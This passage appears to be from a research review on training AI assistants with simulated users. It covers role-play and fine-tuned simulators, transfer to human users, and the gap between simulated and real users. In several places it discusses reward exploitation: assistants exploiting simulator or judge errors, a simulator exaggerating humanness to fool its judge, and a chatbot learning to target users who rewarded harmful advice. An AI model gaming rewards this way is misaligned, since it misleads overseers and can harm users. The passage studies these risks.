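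On WildBench, the assistant trained without a simulator did about as well as the best assistant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practicing on real users' words, whether or not a simulator continues the conversation. WildBench asks for a single reply to a real conversation, which is what this assistant practiced. In simulated conversations, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but no one compared the two in conversations with people.

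In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in the same direction. Their assistant met 39.8% of the WildBench requirements after training on a role-player and 40.6% after training on a fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues had found a gap of 5.1 points with the same starting assistant and real openings. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and rewarded each reply separately, and either change could explain their smaller gap.

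They also trained a simulator to rate the assistant itself, which cut the computation by more than half and gave the best result, 41.4%. Its ratings correlated only 0.38 with people's. An assistant trained this way could exploit errors in both the simulated user's messages and its ratings.

### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues then varied the size of the simulators and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench. For the role-player with personas, they tried two newer models, one the same size as the original and one more than twice as large. Neither produced a significantly better assistant than the original did. The assistant trained with the larger new model won 53.3% of comparisons against the one trained with the smaller, just outside the margin of error, so larger role-players may produce slightly better assistants.

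Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% against the untrained assistant. Only the increase to 32 billion made a significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger fine-tuned simulator learns the range of real messages better, while a larger role-playing simulator just writes more fluently.

However, the simulator's accuracy in predicting real messages improved more from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 14 to 32 billion, so accuracy doesn't fully explain how useful a simulator is for training.

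### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

An assistant that had learned only one simulator's habits should lose much of its gain when tested with another. The table shows how many points each assistant gained over the untrained one, as scored by the training judges. The last row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations.

| Simulated user in the test | Trained on basic role-player | Trained on role-player with personas | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
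|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 20.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Role-player with real openings | 19.6 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Role-player with personas | 16.7 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12.0 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Later fine-tuned simulator | 11.9 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did best with every simulated user, including those not used in its training. The assistant trained on the basic role-player kept only 60% of its gain when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. A company that tested both assistants only on the basic role-player would have seen almost no difference between them.

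The last row also tests whether the simulator was out of date. That simulator was trained on WildChat data from April 2023 to May 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The later simulator was trained on data from a separate period, when most conversations were with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. The assistant's gain was the same with both, so these changes in users and assistants apparently did little harm.

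However, both simulators started from the same model and learned from English conversations in the same collection, which overrepresents very active users. The 283 participants are a more independent check on the simulator's age, but only for writing.

### Unrealistic users or lenient judges

Suh and colleagues attribute the role-player's failure to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Role-players are so cooperative and predictable that the assistant practices on a narrow set of conversations. Consistent with this account, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator extended its lead over one trained on a role-player with each turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the lead stayed flat when the role-player played the user.

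The judges may also have contributed. Language models can overrate qualities such as length and tidy formatting, and participants often described the assistant trained on the basic role-player as thorough and polished but stiff and full of bullet points. Faulty judging alone can't explain the difference between the assistants, because the same judges scored both. But it could add to the effect of an unrealistic simulated user, because judges have less reason to mark down a formulaic draft if the user never objects to it.

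The size of the drop suggests the same conclusion. According to the judges, the assistant kept 60% of its gain with the fine-tuned simulator, but people saw almost no gain. Real users may differ from the fine-tuned simulator far more than the results suggest, or the judges may have rewarded improvements that people don't value. A small gain with people is also possible, since the interval reaches 54.9%. Researchers could find out by having the training judges score the participants' conversations and comparing the scores with people's choices.

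An assistant's skills can fail to transfer to people without any exploitation of the simulator, because the assistant practiced on easy users and learned little that helps with harder ones. Exploitation occurs when training favors replies because the simulator responds to them wrongly. For example, a phrase might make the simulated user say it is satisfied when a person would still be confused. In both cases, results with the simulator overestimate how well the assistant does with people, but with exploitation, further training is more likely to make the assistant worse with them.

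The study shows that training on the basic role-player failed to transfer to people, with whom the trained assistant did about as well as the untrained one. Suh and colleagues report no conversations in which the assistant triggered an error in the simulated user. They also didn't test, with people, versions of the assistant from different stages of training, which could have revealed performance rising and then falling. The temperature experiment with customer-service agents found such a pattern, though only with simulated customers.

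An assistant could exploit the fine-tuned simulator too, by steering conversations into situations missing from the simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues suggest limiting such errors by starting at various points in real conversations and simulating only a few further turns. But this would give the assistant less reason to ask questions that help later in the conversation.

### The gap between simulated and real users

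In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. For each conversation, a language model described the user's behavior, such as how they made requests, gave context and responded to the assistant. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behavior and measured how much the distribution across groups differed between real and simulated users. A score of 0 means the two distributions match.

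| Users compared with the WildChat sample | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

On coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from the sample of real users as other real users were, and on writing they were about 20 times as far. UserLM-8b scored best on writing, but its training data overlap with the test. Larger models were consistently closer to real users in only two of the model families. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced users' terse, businesslike commands and added too many thanks and greetings.

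Many simulators also resembled one another, and mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap only from 0.246 to 0.226.

Mehri and colleagues didn't train assistants, so their scores don't show how large a gap is harmful. A flawed simulator can still produce an assistant that people prefer. The fine-tuned simulator from the 283-person study did, even though Gul and colleagues found that only 14.1% of its conversations were natural, complete and properly ended, far below the rate for real users. When a request had six or seven parts, the figure was about 1%.

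### Simulators trained to pass as people

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from a particular person's. The judge, a large language model, is given the person's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one. It gives a score from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. In early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that seemed more human than the real ones, so the team gave no extra reward for scores above 5.

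They then showed 360 people pairs of replies and asked which one the real person had written. In chatbot conversations, participants picked the simulated reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%.

A perfect simulator would score 50%. This one scored 57%, with a margin of error of 5 points, which suggests that it still exaggerates whatever makes a message look human, despite the limit on the reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

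A simulator can also pass this test without producing the right mix of behavior. Suppose 95% of users accept a draft and 5% object to it. A simulator that always accepts would give a believable reply every time, but an assistant trained on it would never practice handling an objection. Rare responses can matter a great deal, as when Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. The team hasn't yet trained an assistant on its simulator.

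### Realistic conversation and lasting change

A preference-shift penalty needs a model that predicts how people change, and a simulator can write convincing messages without predicting those changes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each participant from their profile.

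When the models were given a participant's initial view, five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction. But their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models predicted changes of view more often than people changed their views, but the predicted changes were smaller.

Such errors can cancel out in an average and still distort a penalty. Suppose 10 of 100 readers move by 2 points and the rest don't move, while a simulator predicts that 20 will move by 1 point. The average shift is 0.2 in both cases. Calculated from the simulator's predictions, a penalty on the squared shift would be half what it should be, and a penalty only on shifts above 1 point would be zero.

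The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. This is a serious weakness for a penalty, which has to distinguish messages that would change people more from those that would change them less. The models couldn't predict participants' final views without their real initial views. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" over many rounds, as each round starts from simulated views that are further from real ones.

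Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found a similar gap on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their mind. Eight language models judged whether each of 6,032 replies had changed the poster's mind. Half of the replies had. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

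People were more receptive to replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A policy penalized according to such a model could use novel or emotional arguments without being penalized enough, because the model would underestimate their effect. The labels are imperfect because a poster may not have read every reply.

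Both studies used general-purpose instruction-following models, so they don't show how a simulator fine-tuned on users' messages would perform. They also measured immediate changes of opinion, not lasting ones.

The simulators Suh and colleagues built cannot represent a lasting change in a user's preferences. Each conversation starts afresh with a fixed user goal. That goal comes from a summary of the whole real conversation, so if the assistant talked the real user into something halfway through, the simulated user may want it from the start. More chat logs could make the simulated messages more realistic, but they wouldn't show what the users wanted a month later.
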